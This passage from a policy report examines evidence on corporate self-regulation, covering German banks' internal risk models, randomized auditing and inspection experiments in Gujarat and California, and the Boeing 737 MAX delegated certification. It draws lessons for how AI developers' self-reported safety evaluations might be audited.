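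Facilities were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are consistent because a firm that promises in order to escape a penalty has what it wanted once the regulator accepts the promise, while regular inspections continue afterward. Self-policing worked worst at the facilities where the public most needed it, since those with a poor record were also less likely to keep their word.

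Regulators do not choose at random which facilities to inspect or threaten. They may threaten those they already expect to misbehave, which could produce part of the pattern even if threats had no effect. If the findings hold for AI, they support inspecting all developers frequently rather than waiting for a scandal and then extracting a promise.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks are the closest match to an AI developer that measures the danger of its own product. Many large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and a higher estimate costs them money, much as finding a dangerous ability can cost a developer money.

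The cost to a bank comes through its capital, which is the money it has from shareholders instead of from depositors and other lenders. Capital absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay, so regulators set a minimum. Banks have reason to hold less than society would like, because governments often rescue a failing bank and so bear part of its losses. For an unsecured company loan, the basic rule is

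capital = 8% × *w* × amount of the loan

where *w* is the risk weight. Under the older approach *w* is 100 percent for nearly every company, so a loan of €1 million requires €80,000 of capital whether the borrower is safe or shaky. An international agreement called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate *w* from their own models. The bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. An estimate of 0.38 percent gives a weight of 65 percent, and the bank needs about €52,000. With an estimate of 0.54 percent it would need about €61,000.

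*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested these estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The main sample covers 2008 to 2012 and includes the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models one group of loans at a time, so the change could take five years. During that time, the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own risk estimates for some loans and on the fixed weight for others, but the bank estimated the risk of both.

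The table gives the average chance of default that banks predicted and the share of loans that did default in the following year.

| Year | Estimate sets capital: predicted | Estimate sets capital: actual | Fixed weight: predicted | Fixed weight: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
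| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Banks predicted too few defaults in every year on loans where their estimate set the capital requirement. On other loans, their predictions were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. The financial crisis alone cannot explain this difference, because it affected both groups of loans and the difference persisted through the recovery.

The two groups could still contain different sorts of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, where one bank's estimate of default risk affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks were predicting the same event, because under German loan contracts a company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower when it affected the capital requirement. For a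 typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by an eighth or more.

Banks underestimated risk most for the safest borrowers, where a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital under the formula. The actual default rate was about nine times the predicted rate in the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, but only 1.2 times in the quarter they rated riskiest. Banks short of capital also gave lower risk estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

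The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, even when the borrower was the same, which suggests that their lending staff had a more realistic view of the risk than the banks gave the regulator. This evidence is thinner than the rest. The register contains no interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from company accounts and repayment schedules, and the comparison of loans to the same company uses fewer than 1,700 observations.

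When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's risk estimate for it did not change significantly, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed a change. The error was larger in loans that banks made after the reform. A model leaves some room for judgement, for example about the quality of a company's managers, and a bank can leave out bad news that is hard to verify. Behn and colleagues write that they are not alleging outright fraud.

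They consider several other explanations:

- A company tends to borrow from whichever bank has the rosiest view of it. Each bank would then end up with the borrowers its model had misjudged, even if it built the model honestly. The researchers cannot rule this out, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates.
- Banks may have moved their most flattering models to the new approach first. Supervisors controlled the order, however, and the models they had approved were slightly better than the rest at telling risky borrowers from safe ones.
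- Strict rules may have stopped banks from correcting their models. If so, banks with more freedom should have done better. In simple averages, the mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave them more freedom.

An approved credit model can rank borrowers well and still understate how many will default. Similarly, an AI developer's tests might correctly show that its new system is more dangerous than the last one, but wrongly place both below the threshold for expensive safeguards.

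Supervisors had approved all these models, and banks had to revalidate them every year. Behn and colleagues suggest that these checks missed the problem because supervisors had hundreds of models to review and looked at them one at a time, with too few defaults in each to prove a bias. Supervisors also could not see the interest rates banks charged. The researchers found the pattern by pooling data from many banks, and an AI regulator could try to do the same with test results from several developers.

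Studies of other banks have produced similar findings. Sizova (2022), in *Banks Next Top Model*, examined whether the rules get banks to reveal their true risk. Her data on 17 banks in Europe, Canada and the United States between 2002 and 2019 suggest that the penalties for a model that performs badly are too small to give banks an incentive to report honestly. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) review the field in *Model-Based Capital Regulation* and conclude that large banks often used their freedom over models to lower their capital requirements. They favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. They contributed to the research they review, so the review is not an independent replication, but several other teams have found underreporting in different data.

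Regulators still let banks use their own models, but with less freedom. The latest Basel rules set a minimum for the default estimate and limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. From 2017 the European Central Bank inspected about 200 models on site. It reported in 2021 that these inspections had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to set capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12 percent of the total for the models it examined. Its guide to such models, revised in July 2025, also covers machine learning, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). A bank that uses machine learning must be able to explain the model adequately and show that it performs well enough to justify its complexity.

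The comparison with AI has limits. A bank's estimate goes into a fixed formula, whereas an AI developer's test scores need not be decisive, so the developer has more room for a convenient judgement. Researchers could also check the banks' predictions against about 6,000 defaults in the sample of German loans. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, so an equally large bias could go unnoticed for much longer. However, outsiders can put their own questions to a released AI model, while they cannot examine a bank's borrowers.

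### What comparisons of firms can establish

A study of a voluntary programme measures, at best, the programme's effect on the kind of firm that joins. It doesn't show what would happen if the law forced all other firms to join too. A study of a legal requirement comes closer to showing this, but it relies on the assumption that places with the law would otherwise have developed like places without it. Both kinds of study can give wrong results if the programme affects the comparison group. For instance, if Responsible Care led campaigners to focus on non-members, and this pushed non-members to pollute less, members would look worse by comparison even though the programme had reduced pollution overall.

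Frontier AI presents a more basic difficulty, because most leading developers already have a safety framework. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few companies, almost all of them usually adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which leaves no others to compare them with. Researchers could still compare promises within one company, as the German study compared loans within one bank. For example, they could check whether a developer finds fewer dangerous abilities when finding them would delay a release than when it would change nothing.

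The results also depend on who produced the outcome data, and what that party stood to gain.

| Outcome | Who produces the figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | The factory estimates and reports them | Careful reporters look dirtier than careless ones |
| Serious accidents | The employer reports them, but deaths and hospital stays are hard to hide | They are too rare to reveal small effects |
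| Violations of air-pollution law | Mostly inspectors | Plants that inspectors seldom visit look clean |
| Share buybacks | The company, in its financial accounts | A change of plan can look like a broken promise |
| Quality of ISO 14001 implementation | Largely the facility's own managers | Managers may describe the system on paper |
| Loan defaults | The bank reports them to the central bank, but a missed payment leaves records elsewhere | Losses can take years to emerge |

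The evidence from banks is strong because it compares a self-reported prediction with an event that the bank could not easily hide. The pollution studies on both sides of the argument compare one self-report with another. King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible Care members may have looked dirtier in 1990 partly because they reported more accurately. The results that AI developers publish in system cards are mostly like the toxic-release figures, because the company that benefits from a low number runs the test and reports the result.

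## Field experiments on who checks the firm

Having an outsider take the measurements may not help if the company chooses and pays the outsider. Two field experiments in India and one study of random inspections in California tested whether changing how firms are checked affects their behavior. The firms that got the new kind of check were chosen at random, so these studies avoid most of the selection problems in the research on Responsible Care.

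### When the plant picks its own auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

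The court had included some safeguards. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

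Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try out a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

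- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to pay for a real audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
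- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old rules. The table compares the engineers' readings with the auditors'. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and the figures for all pollutants are approximate because they come from regression estimates.

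| Share of readings | Old rules: auditor | Old rules: backcheck | New rules: auditor | New rules: backcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants, anywhere below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between about 113 and 150, and 7 percent were above the limit, compared with 59 percent in the backchecks.

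Honest auditors' readings could also bunch just below the limit if plants spent just enough on filters to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. But then the backchecks would have bunched there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure.

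Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. When an audit firm worked under both sets of rules at once, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new ones, so the drop was not due to more honest auditors signing up.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 of a standard deviation lower at plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. But the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand is 30 milligrams per litre, and the average plant that did not send its waste water elsewhere for further treatment was at 191, so it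 could make a large cut and still break the law.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely, which reduced pollution where the penalty was already high, but California's fine is low for a large AI developer.

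The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

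This experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody checked them. Even with backchecks, auditors known for leniency would still attract business if plants chose their own auditors. Some separate evidence supports the bonuses. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect their pay, but anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also have caused the increase.

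For AI, the experiment therefore gives more support to a combined change in who chooses the auditor, who pays and who rechecks the work than to any one of these changes alone.

### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors do not depend on the firm for their pay, but the effect of their visits is hard to measure. They often visit a workplace after an accident. Injuries there tend to fall anyway, because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another, so a useless inspection can look effective.

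Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the regulator could have chosen but did not, matching each pair by industry, region and number of employees.

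Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress, reporting that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They counted insurance claims rather than use employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while making the workplace safer.

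The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were small and statistically insignificant. For employment, the likely range ran from a fall of 0.5 percent to a rise of 5.8 percent, so serious job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was wider, from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent, so the researchers could have missed a moderate loss of business.

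Levine estimates that an inspection saved employers and their insurers at least $98,000 over five years, though most of this figure rests on an insurer's survey of executives about indirect costs. If he is roughly right, many employers had been passing up safety improvements that would have paid for themselves. This resembles the case in Coglianese and Lazer's model where a firm needs only a push to look for problems and then fixes them without further pressure.

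### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested inspections at the same time as their audit experiment, on 960 plants that included the 473 in the audit study. They doubled the inspection rate at half of the plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly, by under four percentage points from a base of about 61 percent of readings within the limit, and the increase was only marginally significant (*Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*, 2018). A letter reminding plants of their legal duties had no significant effect.

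The likely reason is that the extra visits were assigned at random rather than aimed at the worst polluters. When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants most likely to face a serious penalty. Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's decisions and used the model to simulate other ways of assigning inspections. In the simulations, visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

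Officials in Gujarat seem to have used their discretion over where to inspect mostly to find polluters, although it also allowed them to leave a friend's factory alone. Duflo and colleagues took their own pollution readings and did not show them to the regulator. Over the next year, plants with readings at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than similar plants that complied, even after the researchers accounted for the regulator's own recent readings. Officials evidently knew things that were not in their measurements. The researchers still judge the regulator's information to be poor and expect better monitoring to reduce emissions.

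The threefold difference is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits. The experiment randomly varied the number of inspections but not whether officials had discretion, so the estimate of the threefold difference depends on the model being right.

Random inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat because the California regulator drew only from dangerous industries, where an inspector was likely to find something to fix. Employers there also gained from fewer injuries, whereas a plant in Gujarat gained little from cleaner waste water unless it expected a penalty. Responsible Care's results differed in a similar way between accidents and pollution. The Gujarat results suggest that an AI regulator should keep some freedom to investigate the developer or model that worries it most.

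### Honest checks of a bad plan

These experiments show that the way a regulator organises checking can change what auditors report and what firms do. None of them tested whether a firm's own plan was any good, since Gujarat's auditors compared pollution with government limits and California's inspectors enforced state safety rules. Better auditing could therefore reduce policy-practice decoupling, but it would not reduce means-ends decoupling unless the auditor also judged the plan.

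To test the plans, researchers would have to randomly assign firms different planning requirements and then measure the harm they cause. Levine explains how a simpler comparison can mislead, with the example of a voluntary federal programme that recognises employers for managing safety well. Its members have far fewer injuries than average, but a firm must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can become members, so the programme will seem to have made its members safer.

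### Auditors of AI models

No published experiment appears to have varied who chose or paid the auditors of AI models and measured the effect on their reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published in November, still calls for research into when and why independent evaluators can be swayed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) includes a simulation of auditor independence, but this cannot show how real auditors respond to pressure. Proposals for AI audits already include rules on conflicts of interest. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says evaluators should avoid developer payments that depend on the outcome. Gujarat's bonuses avoided this conflict because they came from the central fund and rewarded accuracy, whether the result was good or bad for the plant.

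The Gujarat experiment would be hard to repeat with so few frontier developers. Duflo and colleagues considered even 473 plants too few to test each part of their reform separately. The small number of developers also affects how a reform would work, since Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may protect their reputations more carefully in a concentrated market, although American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI, since *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that each new evaluator must learn the developer's own systems.

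A bigger obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure a model's dangerous abilities. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney about ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly much more favourable to the plant than the engineer's, the auditor was probably at fault. But two honest teams can disagree about whether a model helps with biological weapons because one wrote better prompts or spent longer trying. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), field surveys have found that AI auditors lack shared standards and tools. A regulator could still recheck automated tests if the second team had the same model version and settings. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be much harder for open-ended tests, in which they try any way they can to get dangerous help from a model.

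AI auditors paid from a central fund would still depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could therefore go easy on a developer to be let in next time. The Gujarat reform did not solve a similar access problem. Around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under both the old and new rules, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to stay out under the old rules.

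Researchers could still run a smaller experiment with evaluators instead of developers. They could give many evaluators the same model and test records. They would tell a random half that the developer will choose who gets the next contract, and the other half that a public body will. If the first group rated the model as safer, the difference would be evidence of bias, even if researchers disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

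## The Boeing 737 MAX: how delegated certification missed a dangerous system

Plants in Gujarat had to hire outside auditors, but American aircraft makers do much of the checking with their own staff. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees make compliance findings on the regulator's behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators then obtained the kind of internal emails and test records that outsiders rarely see. Readers can use them to trace what people at Boeing knew, when they knew it, and how much they told the regulator.

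### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Before an airline can fly a new American-made aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety regulations, and the FAA has to find that it does. Certification typically takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes.

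A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can ask for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The FAA then examines only what has changed and anything the changes affect. Boeing took this route with the MAX, the latest version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied in June 2012, and the FAA certified the first MAX on March 8, 2017.

The FAA has relied on people outside the agency to make some of its findings for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint these people individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency who oversaw the work. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a whole company instead.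 An experienced company such as Boeing then chooses which of its employees will act for the FAA. These designees are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays and supervises them. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, designees "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would.

Under the ODA, Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the designees and the FAA's engineers, partly because the FAA wanted fewer questions from designees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) later recommended making the process less bureaucratic so that it would not stifle communication.

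Boeing and the FAA divided certification of the MAX into about 90 plans, and the FAA decided which to keep and which to delegate. In principle, the FAA delegates well-understood, low-risk work and keeps whatever is new or critical to safety. But it learns what is new mainly from the manufacturer. The Special Committee acknowledges that the details Boeing gave early on played a key role in how the FAA chose what to oversee directly. A manufacturer can therefore influence who checks a new system by describing it as a small addition to an old one.

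At first the FAA delegated about a third of the plans. The House committee counts 28 of 87 in 2013, while the Special Committee counts 35 of 93. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing's designees were responsible for 79 of 91, or 87 percent. According to the Special Committee, the FAA delegated more because it had grown more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the delegated plans included those for the flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered the software that later contributed to both crashes.

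Boeing had about 1,500 designees. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, depending on the count. Only 23 or 24 of the staff were engineers, roughly one for every 63 designees. The JATR counted just six senior engineers in the office and two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The ratio of engineers to designees is a rough guide to the FAA's capacity, since designees worked on several aircraft and other FAA offices also took part in certification.

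The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told legislators in March 2019 that doing without delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). Delegation also uses the manufacturer's knowledge of its own product, which is Coglianese and Crum's main argument for letting AI firms write their own plans.

### MCAS, from the first simulator test to the second crash

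The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they made the nose tend to rise too far. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS was triggered based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

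In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, yet it continued to assume that pilots would cope with a malfunction. According to the House committee, at least four designees knew about the test. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, though one slow reaction does not show that most would be slow. The FAA could have asked for more tests if it had known.

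In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes contain a warning that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on earlier 737s. A Boeing lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the team had chosen to keep the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that the same record limited the name to internal use. A designee had agreed to the decision, and was well placed to notice that the description could lead the FAA to look less closely, since it was chosen to avoid a larger review.

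Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In December 2015 Boeing had paid the FAA $12 million to settle cases about other safety failings, and it risked another $24 million if it broke the settlement. In the earlier calculation for a broken promise, being open about MCAS could have cost Boeing far more than the fines it was used to.

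In December 2015 a designee also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. Boeing nonetheless delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor. In its review after the crashes, FAA (2021) listed the single sensor first among the safety issues. The JATR found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted, as quoted by Reuters, so FAA engineers reading them would have found the weakness hard to see.

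The most important change came on March 30, 2016, when two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer more at low speeds. Boeing had designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but now needed it to help meet the FAA's rules on how the aircraft behaves near a stall at low speed. The JATR wrote that a "relatively benign" system had become "much more aggressive". Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed, so its safety assessment described a weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

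One of the two managers was Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer. He told the House committee that when he approved the change he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The manual therefore did not explain a system that could push the nose down by itself. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

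FAA staff involved in test flights knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not, according to Courthouse News, which summarises a timeline published in 2020 by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports from the same timeline that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the change. The people best placed to question the safety assessment therefore depended on hearing about the change from colleagues, who did not tell them.

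In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble adjusting the stabilizer because MCAS kept moving it back. A designee raised concerns about the repeated activation and about false sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about the designee's concerns. The FAA had reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

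The MAX began carrying passengers in May 2017. That August, Boeing told its software supplier that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet. The warning was not considered critical to safety, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every aircraft was supposed to have it. A designee accepted Boeing's plan to delay the fix until 2020. A year after finding the fault, Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the warning as if it worked. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with this fault by the time of the first crash.

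On October 28, 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out how to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, and the crew landed safely. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

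In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA first analysed the system in detail in January 2019. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that several FAA certification engineers said they had not previously seen a full picture of how MCAS worked.

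On March 10, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. This crew had cut the electrical power, as Boeing's emergency checklist instructed, but had not reduced engine power after take-off, and the aircraft reached 450 to 500 knots, according to a hearing memo by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). High speed makes it harder to move the stabilizer by hand. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

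The airlines and crews played some part in both accidents. If the Lion Air captain had recorded the remedy, the next crew might have used it. But Boeing had designed an aircraft that needed an exceptional response from its pilots after a single sensor failed, and its manual omitted the information that would have helped them.

### Pressure on the designees

In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its designees. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the results from a whistleblower. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, told the committee's investigators that they knew about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

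These figures are worrying because designees are meant to act as the regulator. But the survey did not measure how many designees gave in to pressure or approved something unsafe, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. It also covered designees across Boeing, not only those who worked on MCAS.

Other evidence has the same weakness. The FAA opened a formal case after five designees complained of pressure. American Machinist's *FAA Probe Into Pressure on 737 MAX Inspectors* connects the complaints to the MAX, but the timeline summary by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) describes the oversight problems of that period as "not specific to the 737 MAX 8", though it adds that they may still have affected the aircraft's certification. The JATR also found signs of undue pressure, which it thought might come from designees' conflicting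 priorities.

Something other than pressure may explain why designees failed to tell the FAA about MCAS. They had no specific duty to report such concerns, their usual route to the FAA went through Boeing's managers, and colleagues had assured at least one of them that there was no problem. An honest designee under no pressure could have concluded that the matter was closed. A 2020 law made it illegal to put undue pressure on designees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, but such a ban would not by itself give them a reason to report more.

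The pressure would not disappear if FAA employees did all the work. In an FAA-commissioned survey of its aviation safety staff, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people in the wider safety organisation responded, so the true share could be quite different. Individual cases provide firmer evidence. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, and again on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

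### Four inquiries and where they disagree

Each of the four main inquiries had a different task, which accounts for some of the differences between their conclusions.

| Inquiry | How it worked | View of the MAX's certification | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JATR, October 2019 | Aviation specialists reviewed the flight controls, including two weeks with Boeing's records | The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it | No position on the principle; wanted better communication and more FAA involvement in critical areas |
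| Special Committee, January 2020 | Independent experts interviewed the FAA, Boeing and others over six months | The process was rigorous but could improve | Defended the existing system, including its use of designees |
| House committee majority, September 2020 | Democratic staff spent 18 months on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews | Boeing concealed information, and the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" | The FAA delegated too much, and designees had a conflict of interest |
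| Inspector General, February 2021 | The Transportation Department's watchdog audited the FAA's certification and oversight | The FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but it had serious gaps | Boeing's ODA structure did not make designees independent enough |

The Special Committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and thought people spoke more freely because it was not trying to find fault. But this made it poorly suited to discovering whether anyone had hidden something. The House committee had internal emails and whistleblowers, so it is the better source on what Boeing knew.

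One party wrote the House report, and the language is much harsher than in the other reports. The committee's senior Republicans responded to the Inspector General's 2020 timeline by emphasising that the FAA had followed its process and now had to re-examine the assumptions behind its decisions, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. They disputed the Democrats' conclusions more than the dates and documents. A Senate Commerce Committee report found that FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes, so he may not have seen everything.

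The inquiries disagreed about whether Boeing should have needed a new certificate. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether this would have made the MAX safer, and reported that all the experts said no. Some of those interviewed had worked on the certification, so they had a reason to defend it. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX wrote to the Senate that the committee's conclusion was "utterly incorrect". In his view, the amended certificate let Boeing avoid modern requirements, such as those for crew alerting systems. The FAA had excused the MAX from needing a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. The House committee thinks such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

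The inquiries agreed more about the underlying problem than this dispute suggests. The JATR found that the FAA had followed its rules for modified aircraft, and that these rules worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how changes combine. The Special Committee also wanted the FAA to consider how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how multiple changes add up over time.

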